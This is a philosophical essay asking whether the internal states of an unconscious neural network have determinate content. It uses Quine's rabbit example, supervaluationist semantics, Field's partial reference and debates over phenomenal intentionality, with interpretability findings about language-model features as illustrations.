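# Partial reference and supervaluation as models of indeterminate content in an unconscious network

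## The question and the ideas it rests on

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being so. Beliefs, sentences and maps all have content. Many philosophers hold that the physical and behavioural facts about a creature don't fully settle whether its thoughts are about one thing or a close alternative. Some of them add that only conscious experience can settle this. If both views are right, and an artificial neural network (the kind of system behind present-day AI) has no experience, what are its internal states about? Their content might be indeterminate between a few nearly identical candidates, or among many very different ones.

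### One state and three things it could stand for

Suppose a network has an internal state that becomes active whenever its input shows or mentions a rabbit. A photograph of a rabbit activates it, as do the word "rabbit", the French "lapin", and a line about a small long-eared animal eating lettuce.

Real networks have states much like this. The AI company Anthropic found one in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was the bridge's name in English, a discussion of it in Japanese or Greek, or a picture. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described another that was active for eyes, both in prose in several languages and in faces drawn with keyboard characters. An "@" sign alone did not activate this state, but it did once the lines above it had begun to form a head. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers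 gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line of verse ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity that they labelled "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When they subtracted the activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

Researchers call such states features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, applies the word to any representation in a model that corresponds to a concept people can understand. It also sets a test: raising or lowering the activity should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. The "rabbit" activity in the verse experiment passes. But the label came from the researchers, and they could have chosen others. The state in the example might stand for:

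- rabbits, the animals;
- undetached rabbit parts, meaning ears, paws and the rest while they are still attached to a rabbit;
- the usual signs of a rabbit, such as long-eared outlines, the word itself, and whatever else went along with rabbits in the network's training.

The second candidate comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his argument step by step. A translator meets people whose language is wholly unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". To check, she points to other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker assents. When she points to an owl, the speaker dissents. A second translator suspects that these people do not think in terms of whole objects, and translates the word as "Lo,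 an undetached rabbit-part". The speaker's answers support his guess as well as hers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached ear or paw. In the network's case, images and text replace the pointing and the network's activity replaces the assent, but the evidence still supports both translations equally.

The third candidate is more familiar to engineers. Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses an image classifier that treated snowy landscapes as pictures of wolves because every wolf in its training set stood in snow. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, raise a related worry about language models, asking whether they represent real-world entities at all or only grammar and which words occur together. In the verse experiment, the planned ending had to rhyme with "grab it". Only words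 rhyme, so the word "rabbit" is at least as good a candidate there as the animal.

### Content, reference and truth conditions

"Feature" can mean either a pattern of activity inside the network or the thing in the world that the pattern is about. Williams and colleagues recommend the standard philosophical terms, in which the internal pattern is the vehicle and what it represents is the content. Researchers may know a vehicle exactly and still have to ask what it represents. This report is concerned only with the content.

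Reference is the relation between a term, or a state that works like a term, and the thing it stands for. The truth conditions of a whole sentence or belief-like state are the ways the world could be that would make it true. What a part refers to affects the truth conditions of the whole. If the rabbit state combines with others into a state that an observer would report as "There is a rabbit in the garden", the truth of the combined state depends on which candidate the rabbit state stands for.

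| Situation | Rabbits | Undetached rabbit parts | Usual signs of a rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit sits on the lawn in plain view | true | true | true |
| The garden is empty | false | false | false |
| A cardboard rabbit stands on the lawn | false | false | true |
| A rabbit sleeps under the shed and has left no trace | true | true | false |

The first two candidates give the same verdict in every row. Candidates that agree over a stated range of cases are near-equivalent, and the range has to be stated because they can disagree outside it. For example, "There is exactly one rabbit in the garden" is true when a single rabbit is there, but that rabbit has many parts. Anyone who keeps the second candidate must therefore reinterpret "exactly one" as well, perhaps so that all the parts of one animal count once. Changing the content of one state usually forces changes elsewhere, so philosophers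 compare whole interpretations rather than single words.

### Interpretation, and what it means to give a network a goal

An interpretation assigns contents to all the states of a system together. In the classic statement of the task, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined working out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means from every physical fact about him. Donald Davidson, who had named the project "radical interpretation" a year earlier, allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds a version for machines, in which the interpreter works out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with the relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's version was a thought experiment because nobody knows that much about a brain, but researchers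 already have most of the facts about a network.

Chalmers sorts most theories of what fixes content by two principles. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those of training. On the use principle, a state represents whatever the behaviour it drives is directed at. He thinks neither principle is likely to be enough alone, and that theories built on use "often leave many indeterminacies".

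The rabbit state correlates with rabbits exactly as well as with their attached parts, and anything the network does about rabbits it also does about those parts, so neither principle separates these two candidates. In training, the network received rabbits only through pictures and text, so the state may well correlate better with these signs than with the animals. Whether that counts in favour of the signs depends on which correlations a theory treats as relevant. An interpretation is admissible if it conflicts with none of the facts that fix content, whatever those turn out to be, and the admissible set contains all such interpretations.

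A goal attribution is a claim that a system wants, aims at or pursues something. It must specify both a content and the system's attitude towards that content. As Chalmers points out, finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system does not show whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and the system might aim at an outcome it represents or merely predict it. Under the use principle, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. On an undemanding reading, even a thermostat has a desire, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

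Suppose the network controls a garden gate and some sprinklers, and an observer says that it aims to keep rabbits out of the garden. A good fence serves this goal whether the network's rabbit state stands for rabbits or for undetached rabbit parts. But if the state stands for the signs of rabbits, removing the cardboard rabbit counts as progress, and the rabbit asleep under the shed does not count as a failure.

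### Indeterminacy is not ignorance

Quine held that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, so a better translator would have nothing to find out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this scepticism "not epistemological but constitutive". His reason was a form of physicalism on which there is no fact about a matter unless the physical facts settle it. Much uncertainty about real networks is instead ignorance of facts that do exist. Demichelis treats the wolf classifier as a case of Quine's problem, but testing it on a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield would soon show whether it responds to wolves or to snow. Quine's problem arises after that test. If the classifier responds to snow, its "wolf" state could mean snow, and be correct about the snowfield, or mean wolves, and be incorrect. More pictures will not decide between these readings. If the remaining facts about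 training, use and surroundings do not decide either, the content is indeterminate.

### The view that consciousness fixes content

Phenomenal intentionality is content that a state has in virtue of what it is like to be in it. Someone who sees a red cube has an experience with a certain character, and according to defenders of the idea that character is enough to make the experience represent a red cube. *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three theses of increasing strength:

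- Weak: some states with content have it in this way.
- Moderate: every state with content either has it in this way or owes it at least partly to states that do.
- Strong: every state with content has it in this way.

Few philosophers defend the strong thesis, chiefly David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici. Its standard difficulty is that people seem to keep beliefs, such as the belief that grass is green, while they are thinking of something else, and those beliefs then have no feel. Most defenders of the general approach accept only the moderate thesis, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the phenomenal intentionality theory proper. The weak thesis has many adherents, including philosophers who explain consciousness in terms of content rather than the reverse. All three theses concern only actual states, but this restriction doesn't exempt a network that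 somebody has built and switched on.

The weak thesis has no consequences for a network without experience, but if the strong thesis is true, such a network has no contents, so there is nothing to be indeterminate. It may still be useful to treat the network's states as if they had contents. Mendelovici says much the same about the unconscious states that cognitive scientists find in human brains.

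The consequences of the moderate thesis depend on how unconscious states are supposed to get their content from conscious ones. John Searle held that an unconscious state has content only as a disposition to produce conscious states. A network that never has experiences has no such dispositions, and so no content. For Uriah Kriegel, an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter, perfectly rational and informed of all the other facts, would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The content then derives from the interpreter's experience, so the network needs none of its own. On this view the network would have contents, and they would be as determinate as the ideal interpreter's ascriptions.

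The claim that content without consciousness must be indeterminate is not part of any of the three theses. Several of the same philosophers use this further claim as an argument for the theory, and it is the one that suggests an unconscious network's contents could be highly indeterminate.

The question is about a network assumed to have no experience. Chalmers says the standard view is that current AI systems are not conscious, and he thinks it entirely possible that later ones will be. He also thinks that a system can have representations and goals in the undemanding sense in which a thermostat has them, whether or not it has a mind. That sense is enough to raise the question. A reader who doubts that these are real representations can still ask how many ways there are to treat the network as if it had contents, and how much those ways differ.

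### How many candidates, and how much they disagree

Besides Quine's two translators, a third might have written "rabbit time-slice", meaning a brief stretch of a rabbit's history, and a fourth "manifestation of rabbithood". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are infinitely many such alternatives. They are incompatible accounts of what "gavagai" refers to, but if each had a column in the table above, every new column would be identical to the first. By contrast, if a network has only two candidates for its rabbit state, the animals and the signs, they disagree in half the rows. The number of candidates is therefore separate from how much they disagree, and the word "indeterminate" can describe a large amount of either.

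On the philosopher Hartry Field's notion of partial reference, a term with several candidates can refer partly to each of them. Supervaluationist semantics gives a way to work out what is true despite such a spread, by counting a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible interpretation. It doesn't specify which interpretations are admissible, so two questions remain for an unconscious network. The first is how much the admissible interpretations differ, and over which cases. The second is how much they can differ before a goal attribution stops being true. For example, can "it aims to keep rabbits out of the garden" still be true of a network when the admissible interpretations disagree about the cardboard rabbit, or about the rabbit under the shed?

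## Supervaluation: truth on every admissible interpretation

Ordinary semantics assumes that a language has one correct interpretation, which pairs each name with an object and each predicate with the set of things it applies to. A sentence is true if it is true on that interpretation. Supervaluationist semantics uses the same kind of interpretation but allows that the facts may permit several, and it evaluates each sentence on all of them.

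Van Fraassen first used supervaluation in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (1966) for names that refer to nothing, such as "Pegasus". Nothing seems to make "Pegasus is white" true or false, but "Pegasus is white or Pegasus is not white" is true whichever truth value we give "Pegasus is white". In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Fine applied the method to vague words, taking each interpretation as one way of making the whole language precise. The method also suits words that aren't vague, such as Newton's "mass". Field took it to refer partly to each of two quantities that physicists have distinguished since Einstein: relativistic mass, which grows with an object's speed, and proper mass, which doesn't.

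### Supertrue, superfalse and neither

Suppose the admissible set has at least one member. A sentence is then:

- supertrue if it is true on every interpretation in the set;
- superfalse if it is false on every interpretation in the set;
- in the gap if it is true on some and false on others.

Each interpretation is classical, so every sentence is either true or false on it. A sentence falls in the gap when it is true on some admissible interpretations and false on others. Most supervaluationists identify truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity, which makes a sentence in the gap neither true nor false. Roberts, in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, points out that this identification is an extra step and argues against it. One can hold that supertruth guarantees truth without holding that sentences in the gap have no truth value.

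Fine argues against extending the usual truth tables with a third truth value, "indefinite". His example is a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red, so that "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because nothing is both. But "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it amounts to "The blob is pink". Both conjunctions have two indefinite parts but they differ in value, so no table that calculates a conjunction's value from the values of its parts can be right about both. The same argument counts against theories with more truth values, including degrees of truth, if they make every conjunction of indefinite sentences indefinite.

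Admissible interpretations draw the boundary between pink and red in different places, but each puts the blob on exactly one side of it. So "The blob is pink and red" is superfalse, while "The blob is pink or red" is supertrue even though neither "The blob is pink" nor "The blob is red" is supertrue.

A true disjunction with no true disjunct strikes many people as absurd. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, say that the sentence about the blob doesn't even seem true. Anyone who asserts it invites the question "Which is it?" and can't answer, though not for lack of information. Braun and Sider conclude that a sentence without a unique meaning is never true, so even "A man with no hairs on his head is bald" is not, strictly speaking, true. They keep supertruth but call it approximate truth. On their account, people can acceptably ignore the differences between candidate meanings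 when the sentence is true on all of them.

This dispute has limited importance for a network. Braun and Sider sort sentences much as supervaluationists do, and they deny strict truth to nearly everything people say, so lacking strict truth would not set a network apart from a person. A reader who shares their doubts can take "supertrue" below to mean "as good as true".

### Linked choices

The blob example works only because the boundaries of "pink" and "red" move together. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field 2000) gives a cleaner example, which Field credits to Robert Brandom. Some English speakers lose contact with everyone else before anyone has developed the theory of complex numbers, and they later develop it independently. The number −1 has two square roots, which we call i and −i. They write these roots as `/` and `\`. Which of their signs stands for i?

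Field answers that there is no fact of the matter. The numbers 1 and −1 differ in structure, since 1 is its own square and −1 is not, but no such difference separates i from −i. Replacing "i" with "−i" throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth value unchanged, so nothing in the community's mathematics could favour one translation over the other.

Either sign can therefore refer to either root, but the two signs can't refer to the same one, because the speakers insist that `/` and `\` are different numbers.

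| `/` stands for | `\` stands for | Their sum | Their product | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | −i | 0 | 1 | yes |
| −i | i | 0 | 1 | yes |
| i | i | 2i | −1 | no |
| −i | −i | −2i | −1 | no |

The community's textbooks will include the elementary theorems that the two numbers add up to 0 and that their product is 1. Both are supertrue because they hold in each of the first two rows. If the choices were independent, all four rows would be admissible and both theorems would be in the gap. "`/` is the same number as i" is in the gap anyway, but no one's mathematics uses that sentence.

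Field thinks our own "i" is also indeterminate between the two square roots of −1. He says it would be chauvinistic to suppose that we can single out one of them when nobody else can. We fail to notice the indeterminacy because our word "refers" is indeterminate too, and its interpretation varies with that of "i". Any interpretation that assigns a root to "i" also makes "refers" relate "i" only to that root. So "'i' refers to i" is supertrue, while "`/` refers to i" is not.

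### A network with two states

Fine and Field wrote about human language, so applying their ideas to a network is an inference. It seems safe, because the definitions require only states with interpretations, not speakers.

Take the garden network again, and give it two internal states. The rabbit state turns the sprinklers on. The clear state keeps them off. Each suppresses the other, and throughout training exactly one of them was active at a time. Suppose that three interpretations are admissible:

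1. The rabbit state represents that there is a rabbit in the garden, and the clear state that there is none.
2. The rabbit state represents that there are undetached rabbit parts in the garden, and the clear state that there are none.
3. The rabbit state represents that the usual signs of a rabbit are in the garden, and the clear state that there are none.

The table shows how the contents of the two states fare in four situations, whether or not the states are active.

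| Situation | Rabbit state | Clear state | At least one is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rabbit sits on the lawn in plain view | supertrue | superfalse | supertrue | superfalse |
| The garden is empty | superfalse | supertrue | supertrue | superfalse |
| A cardboard rabbit stands on the lawn | in the gap | in the gap | supertrue | superfalse |
| A rabbit sleeps under the shed and has left no trace | in the gap | in the gap | supertrue | superfalse |

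The cardboard rabbit is analogous to Fine's blob. The clear state is correct about the cardboard rabbit on the first two interpretations, and the rabbit state is correct on the third. So it is supertrue that one of the two states is correct, although there is no fact about which one.

This result depends on linking the interpretation of one state to the interpretation of the other. Suppose a mixed interpretation took the rabbit state to be about rabbits and the clear state to be about signs. Both states would then be wrong when the cardboard rabbit is on the lawn, and both would be right when the real one is hidden under the shed. But the network always uses the two states as alternatives, which is a reason to exclude the mixed interpretation. Whether such facts about use fix content is a further question, but anyone who thinks they do must interpret the states together.

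The third interpretation alone produces every gap in the table. A sentence is supertrue only if it is true on every admissible interpretation, so one interpretation on which it is not true is enough to rule out supertruth, however many others make it true. The theory does not weight interpretations.

### What "determinately" does to logic

So far classical logic is intact, since a classical tautology is true on every interpretation. Problems arise when we add a word for supertruth to the language. Let "Determinately, S" be true if S is true on every admissible interpretation, and false otherwise. Suppose an argument is valid if it always preserves supertruth.

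Roberts considers Mark, who is borderline bald. From "Mark is bald" we can infer "Mark is determinately bald" (Roberts uses "definitely"), because whenever the first is supertrue, the second is too. Likewise, from "Mark is not bald" we can infer "Mark is determinately not bald". Each assumption therefore leads to "Mark is determinately bald or determinately not bald". Proof by cases is the classical rule that whatever follows from each of two alternatives follows from their disjunction. The rule fails here because the disjunction "Mark is bald or Mark is not bald" is a tautology, but the conclusion is false, since Mark is a borderline case.

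Three other rules fail with it:

- Conditional proof would turn the valid inference into a valid conditional, "If Mark is bald, he is determinately bald". On any interpretation that counts Mark as bald, this conditional has a true first half and a false second half.
- Contraposition would let one infer "Mark is not bald" from "Mark is not determinately bald". The premise is supertrue and the conclusion is in the gap.
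- Reductio ad absurdum fails for "Mark is bald but not determinately bald". The assumption leads to a contradiction, yet its negation isn't supertrue.

These failures are useful to a supervaluationist, because the rules that fail would otherwise support an argument that nothing is ever indeterminate. Field calls it Williamson's puzzle, after Timothy Williamson. Applied to the network, the argument starts from the premise that the rabbit state is either right about the cardboard rabbit or not. If it is right, that is a determinate fact, and if it isn't, that is a determinate fact too. So there is a determinate fact either way. If this argument worked, it would work for every state of every system, and nobody would need consciousness to explain how content becomes determinate.

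Williamson accepts such conclusions for vague words, holding that "rich" has an exact boundary which nobody can discover. Field finds this "beyond belief". Science recognises some facts that nobody could find out, such as some details of the inside of a black hole, but he doesn't think the borderline of "rich" is like that. The supervaluationist can instead reject the two middle steps. "If the state is right, then it is determinately right" is false on the third interpretation, where the state is right about the cardboard rabbit but not determinately so.

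One could save the classical rules by redefining a valid argument as one that preserves truth on each interpretation separately. The inference from "bald" to "determinately bald" would then be invalid. But validity would no longer be defined as preserving what most supervaluationists call truth.

### A state can be right without having a settled content

The claim that what the rabbit state represents is supertrue sounds like the separate claim that it is supertrue that the state represents that there is a rabbit in the garden, for example.

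When a rabbit sits on the lawn in plain view, the first claim holds, because the state is correct whether it is about rabbits, their parts or their signs. The second claim fails, at least if the observer's own word "rabbit" means only the animals, because the state represents that there is a rabbit only on the first of these interpretations. The sentence "The state represents that there is a rabbit in the garden" is therefore neither true nor false, even though the state is correct on all three interpretations.

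The reverse can happen too. Suppose a network's rabbit state has only one admissible content, that there is a rabbit in the garden, and the state becomes active one night when the garden is empty. It is then supertrue that the state represents a rabbit as being in the garden, but that content is superfalse.

So accurate performance is evidence for the first claim but may not be evidence for the second. A network could be right on every admissible interpretation, in every situation it meets, even if no precise statement of what it represents is supertrue. The rabbit state still represents something on each interpretation, so it is supertrue that it has a content, even though there is no particular content that it determinately has.

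Heagren (2024), in *Supervaluationism about Vague Names Cannot Account for Statements about Those Names*, argues that supervaluationism can't make two sentences about a vague name true together. "Everest" is a vague name, since it is unclear exactly where the mountain stops. Heagren takes it to be plainly true both that the referent of "Everest" is Everest and that Everest's name is vague. If each interpretation gives the name one precise referent, the first sentence is true on all of them, but the name is not vague on any of them, so the second sentence is superfalse (false on every interpretation). If the name instead keeps its many referents when a sentence mentions it in quotation marks, the second sentence is true but the first is not.

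The operator "determinately" seems to solve this problem. Calling a name vague can mean that there is no object to which it determinately refers. This is a statement about the whole set of admissible interpretations, so it can be true even on an interpretation that gives the name a single referent. Both of Heagren's sentences are then supertrue, as are the parallel statements about the rabbit state. However, this solution relies on the same operator that disrupted the classical rules.

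### Reports of what a speaker said or a network believes

Stephen Schiffer raised a harder problem, which *Supervaluationism and the Report of Vague Contents*, by García-Carpintero, describes and tries to solve. Al points and tells Bob, "Ben was there." Later Bob points the same way and says, "Al said that Ben was there." For a supervaluationist, "there" refers indeterminately to a vast number of precise regions that differ by tiny amounts. Al's remark can still be supertrue, since Ben may well have been in all of them. But Bob's report is supertrue only if Al said, of each precise region, that Ben was in it. Schiffer objects that Al didn't say this of any of them, so Bob's report would be false on every interpretation, although it is obviously true.

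Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin described a similar difficulty using Kilimanjaro as an example. Let Sparky be a single atom near the foot of the mountain. Nothing in Al's mind or brain, or in the causes of Al's words, determines whether a remark about Kilimanjaro is about the body of land that includes Sparky or the one that excludes it. If Al were saying the same thing about every candidate body of land, each true thought of Al's about Kilimanjaro would come with billions of false ones, because at most one candidate can be the mountain.

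Brian Weatherson and Rosanna Keefe reply that each interpretation must assign the same region to Bob's "there" as to Al's. On each interpretation, Al then said exactly what Bob reports.

García-Carpintero instead holds, with Frege, that words can change their reference inside a report. In Bob's report, "there" stands for a place as Al picked it out, by perceiving it in a way that didn't let him distinguish the precise regions in a certain range. Part of the content of Al's remark is paired with this whole range. Bob's report is true because that part represents each region in the range, and Al need not have had a precise thought about any of them. Al had one imprecise thought, as thoughts are ordinarily counted.

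Schiffer objected that this treats ordinary words as ambiguous and admits vague things into the world, which supervaluationism was supposed to avoid. García-Carpintero answers that the theory needs precision only in the part of the world that doesn't depend on minds and language. He says that representing the world adds imprecise items to it, but that these depend entirely on precise ones. On ambiguity, he says Schiffer has shown only that supervaluationism is false if words never shift their reference in this way. That seems fair, though relying on such a shift makes the theory less simple.

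The same problem arises for networks, though none of these writers discusses them. Suppose the garden network never distinguishes rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. One could argue that it doesn't believe specifically that a rabbit is there, or specifically that rabbit parts are there, so every precise report of its belief would be false. But the same reasoning would imply that people lack most of their beliefs about mountains. If the reasoning is sound, it counts against supervaluationism in general and doesn't show that networks are a special case.

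The replies do give different results when the speaker is a person and the subject is a network. Linking the choices works between Al and Bob because their words leave the same things open. But an observer's word "rabbit" doesn't apply to cardboard, so it can't match the network's state on the third interpretation. "The network believes that there is a rabbit in the garden" is therefore false on that interpretation and neither true nor false overall. If experience also settles whether the observer means rabbits or their parts, as some defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold, the word can't match the network's state on the second interpretation either. So the more determinate human content is, the less linking the choices helps with reports about an unconscious network.

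García-Carpintero's account may apply better to an unconscious network. He describes human ways of picking something out partly as types of perceptual experience, which such a network doesn't have. But their role in the theory is to represent a range of precise things without telling them apart, and a pattern of activity could do that. An observer could then truly say of rabbits that the network represents them as being in the garden, and could truly say the same of rabbit parts and of signs. These would be three descriptions of one imprecise state. It would be false to say that the network represents rabbits rather than signs, because the state isn't that precise. Since the account permits all three descriptions, an observer could abuse it by mentioning only the most alarming candidate or only the most reassuring one.

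### Two alternatives

Hannes Leitgeb's Ramsey semantics starts from the same set of admissible interpretations but has no truth-value gaps. It is named after Frank Ramsey, who showed how to replace a term in a theory with the statement that something plays that term's role. In classical semantics, the facts are assumed to single out one intended interpretation, and a sentence is true if it is true on that interpretation. Ramsey semantics requires only that there is some admissible interpretation on which the truth of every sentence depends. If several interpretations are admissible, no fact settles which one this is.

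All sentences must be evaluated on the same interpretation. If each sentence were evaluated on whichever interpretation made it true, "The rabbit state is right about the cardboard rabbit" and "The rabbit state is wrong about the cardboard rabbit" would both be true. With a shared interpretation, exactly one of them is true, though neither is determinately true. Every true disjunction has a true disjunct, and the classical rules still hold even when the language includes "determinately".

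The drawback of Ramsey semantics is that some sentences are true although nothing in the world makes them so. Unlike Williamson's view, it posits no hidden fact about where the boundary lies. For someone studying a network, it differs little in practice from supervaluation. Whatever is supertrue is also true on Ramsey semantics, and finding out which attributions the facts support still requires checking every admissible interpretation.

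In his 2000 paper, Field changes the account of belief instead. He thinks the usual explanation of "determinately" is circular. On that explanation, a sentence is determinately true if it is true on all admissible interpretations, and an interpretation is admissible if it is correct or if there is no determinate fact about whether it is correct. The definition of "admissible" therefore uses the notion being explained. Field proposes to explain "determinately" by its role in thought, much as philosophers explain objective chance by its connection with degrees of belief.

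On the standard picture, a rational person's degrees of belief in a sentence and in its negation add up to 1. Field lets them add up to less when the person suspects indeterminacy. Let P be an ordinary probability function, which he treats as a useful fiction, and let D mean "determinately". The person's actual degree of belief in a sentence A is

Q(A) = P(DA).

Suppose a researcher wonders whether the rabbit state's content is true when only a cardboard rabbit is in the garden, and let A be the sentence that it is. Suppose also that P gives 0.2 to the facts settling that A is true, 0.1 to their settling that it is false, and 0.7 to their settling neither. The researcher's degree of belief is then 0.2 in A and 0.1 in not-A. The remaining 0.7 measures how far the researcher regards the question as indeterminate. Belief in "A or not-A" is still 1, because that disjunction is determinately true.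 In the square-root example, someone who adds the foreign signs to our language should have degree of belief 0 that `/` is i, 0 that `\` is i, and 1 that one or the other is.

Field's proposal gives a clear way to tell indeterminacy from ignorance. A researcher who gives 0.5 to A and 0.5 to not-A is treating the question as having an unknown answer, and should look for evidence. One who gives 0 to both thinks there is no answer to find. Many researchers will be somewhere in between, since they may not know whether the remaining facts about training and use settle the content. They can use the proposal to express how much of their doubt is of each kind. But it only describes what it is to regard a question as indeterminate, so researchers can't use it to find out which questions about a network are indeterminate.

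### Where the admissible set stops

Suppose some of the network's training pictures showed hares, and these also activated the rabbit state. "Rabbits or hares" would surely not be an admissible reading of the state if there were ten hares among a million rabbits, but it surely would be if there were a million of each. It is hard to believe that the facts that fix content determine an exact threshold between these cases.

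Part of this is ignorance, since philosophers disagree about which correlations matter to content and one of them may be right. But the correct theory would probably still contain vague expressions such as "normal conditions" or "often enough". Braun and Sider make the same point about colour. In a row of patches that shades from red to pink, the last clearly red patch is no easier to find than the last red one. They conclude that their own term for an admissible interpretation, "legitimate disambiguation", has no unique meaning.

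In Field's logic, if something is determinately so, then it is determinate that it is determinately so. But if something is not determinately so, that fact need not be determinate. A sentence may therefore be neither determinately true, nor determinately false, nor determinately borderline, and Field thinks this describes many situations well. The researcher's degree of belief is 0.2 that A is determinately true and 0.1 that it is determinately false, which leaves 0.7. If only 0.5 of that goes to A being determinately borderline, the three degrees of belief add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 reflects doubt about where indeterminacy begins.

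For the network, this blurs the lines that separate the gap from the superfalse and the supertrue. Leaving signs of rabbits aside, suppose that a hare is alone in the garden. What the rabbit state represents is superfalse if the reading "rabbits or hares" is inadmissible, and in the gap if it is admissible. If there is no fact about whether the reading is admissible, there is no fact about which description is correct. When a rabbit sits on the lawn in plain view, the doubtful reading makes no difference, because what the state represents is true on that reading too. An observer can therefore rely on some claims about a network without a complete list of its admissible interpretations, provided that the doubtful ones give the same truth value as the rest in the case at hand.

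## The case that the content would be wide open

Some philosophers think that experience helps fix the content of human thought in a way that no physical fact could. If they are right, a network without experience has only the facts that Quine found insufficient to fix content. This seems to imply a very large admissible set, although many of their examples involve only two candidates, which are often almost impossible to tell apart in practice. Only some of the examples support a wider set.

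### The determinacy argument

Horgan and Tienson (2002) rejected the common view that what a mental state feels like is independent of what it is about. They hold that thinking has a feel of its own, which philosophers call cognitive phenomenology, beyond any sensation or mental image accompanying it. For example, someone can hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. Horgan and Tienson say the whole experience differs between the two, even if the sound is the same.

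Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) and Horgan and Graham (2012) used the idea to answer Quine. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, sets out their argument in five steps, though he rejects it:

1. There are generally determinate facts about what people believe and mean.
2. The physical facts could not fix them.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, only cognitive phenomenology can.
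4. So there are determinate facts about what people believe and mean only if cognitive phenomenology fixes them.
5. So cognitive phenomenology fixes what people believe and mean.

In support of step 2, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth and still can't tell whether people think about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. In support of step 3, Graham, Horgan and Tienson say that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts".

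The argument is about people, but it has a consequence for an unconscious network, which has physical states and no phenomenology. If physical facts can't fix content and only phenomenology can, nothing fixes the network's contents. This consequence doesn't depend on step 1, so even someone who thinks human thought is indeterminate could accept it.

Graham, Horgan and Tienson conclude that, apart from phenomenology, there is no "one, determinate, right answer" about what a state represents. That would be true even if the state had only two admissible interpretations, so it doesn't follow that the contents are wide open.

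Pautz objects that philosophers have offered many physicalist answers to Quine, and that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute each one nor give a general reason why all of them must fail. An answer that works for people might work for a network too.

Pautz's other objection does not support determinate content in an unconscious network. He thinks that sensory experience, together with facts about how a person functions, may be enough to make human thought as determinate as it is. To show that cognitive phenomenology is also necessary, its defenders would have to show that a community with our bodies, our language and all our sensory experiences, but without the extra feel of thinking, would have much less determinate thoughts than ours. That seems hard to do. But an unconscious network would also lack the sensory experience that Pautz thinks may help make human thought determinate.

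The argument's positive claim, that phenomenology makes content determinate, also has thin support. Horgan and Graham called a detailed account of how it does so "an agenda item for the future". White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, describes such claims as "largely programmatic" and tries to improve on them for perception. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that phenomenology could determine content only if the two varied together in a certain way, which nobody has shown. They doubt that it determines any content outside perception. If they are right, experience determines less of the content of human thought than the argument assumes, and people and unconscious networks differ less in this respect.

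### Pautz's cases

*The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness* (Pautz 2017) describes a planet called Black-and-White Earth. Every object there is black, grey or white on the outside and has a smaller coloured object inside it. Black rocks always contain red ones. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so that changing either would change the other. When Mary, who lives there, looks at a black rock, the outer black and the inner red both cause the state of her visual system. This raises the question of which colour that state is about.

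Pautz thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one exactly specified causal relation and say that a state represents whichever colour stands in that relation to it, because the other colour stands in an almost identical relation to the same state. But he thinks Mary has an experience of black or of red, and that it makes no sense to say there is no fact about which. He concludes that being conscious of a colour isn't a physical relation of this kind.

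If Mary had no experience, this reason for insisting on an answer would disappear. Pautz discusses a "Simple System", perhaps an insect or a robot, that can detect perfume but has no experiences. A chemical in the air causes a pattern of activity in the system, and the pattern causes an inner sentence, "this is here". The sentence could be about the chemical or about the pattern, and Pautz thinks the choice is only a matter of interpretation.

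In both cases, the candidates are different links in one causal chain. The garden network has a similar problem, since a rabbit causes a picture of a rabbit, which causes the network's rabbit state. But a sign of a rabbit can easily occur without a rabbit, as with a cardboard one, whereas the two colours always occur together on Mary's planet. So the candidates for a real network's states may differ more than Pautz's do.

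In another of Pautz's cases, the candidate contents are far apart. In Harry's species, a certain brain state normally responds to blue. In Sally's species, which evolved on another planet, the same state normally responds to yellow. Harry and Sally have a child, whose brain spontaneously goes into this state and produces a hallucination. If a state's history fixes its content, blue and yellow are equally good candidates for what the child's state represents. Pautz again says that there must be a fact about what the hallucination is like. But for an unconscious system with the same mixed history, there doesn't have to be a fact about whether the state represents blue or yellow. Engineers could perhaps create a network with such a history by merging two others.

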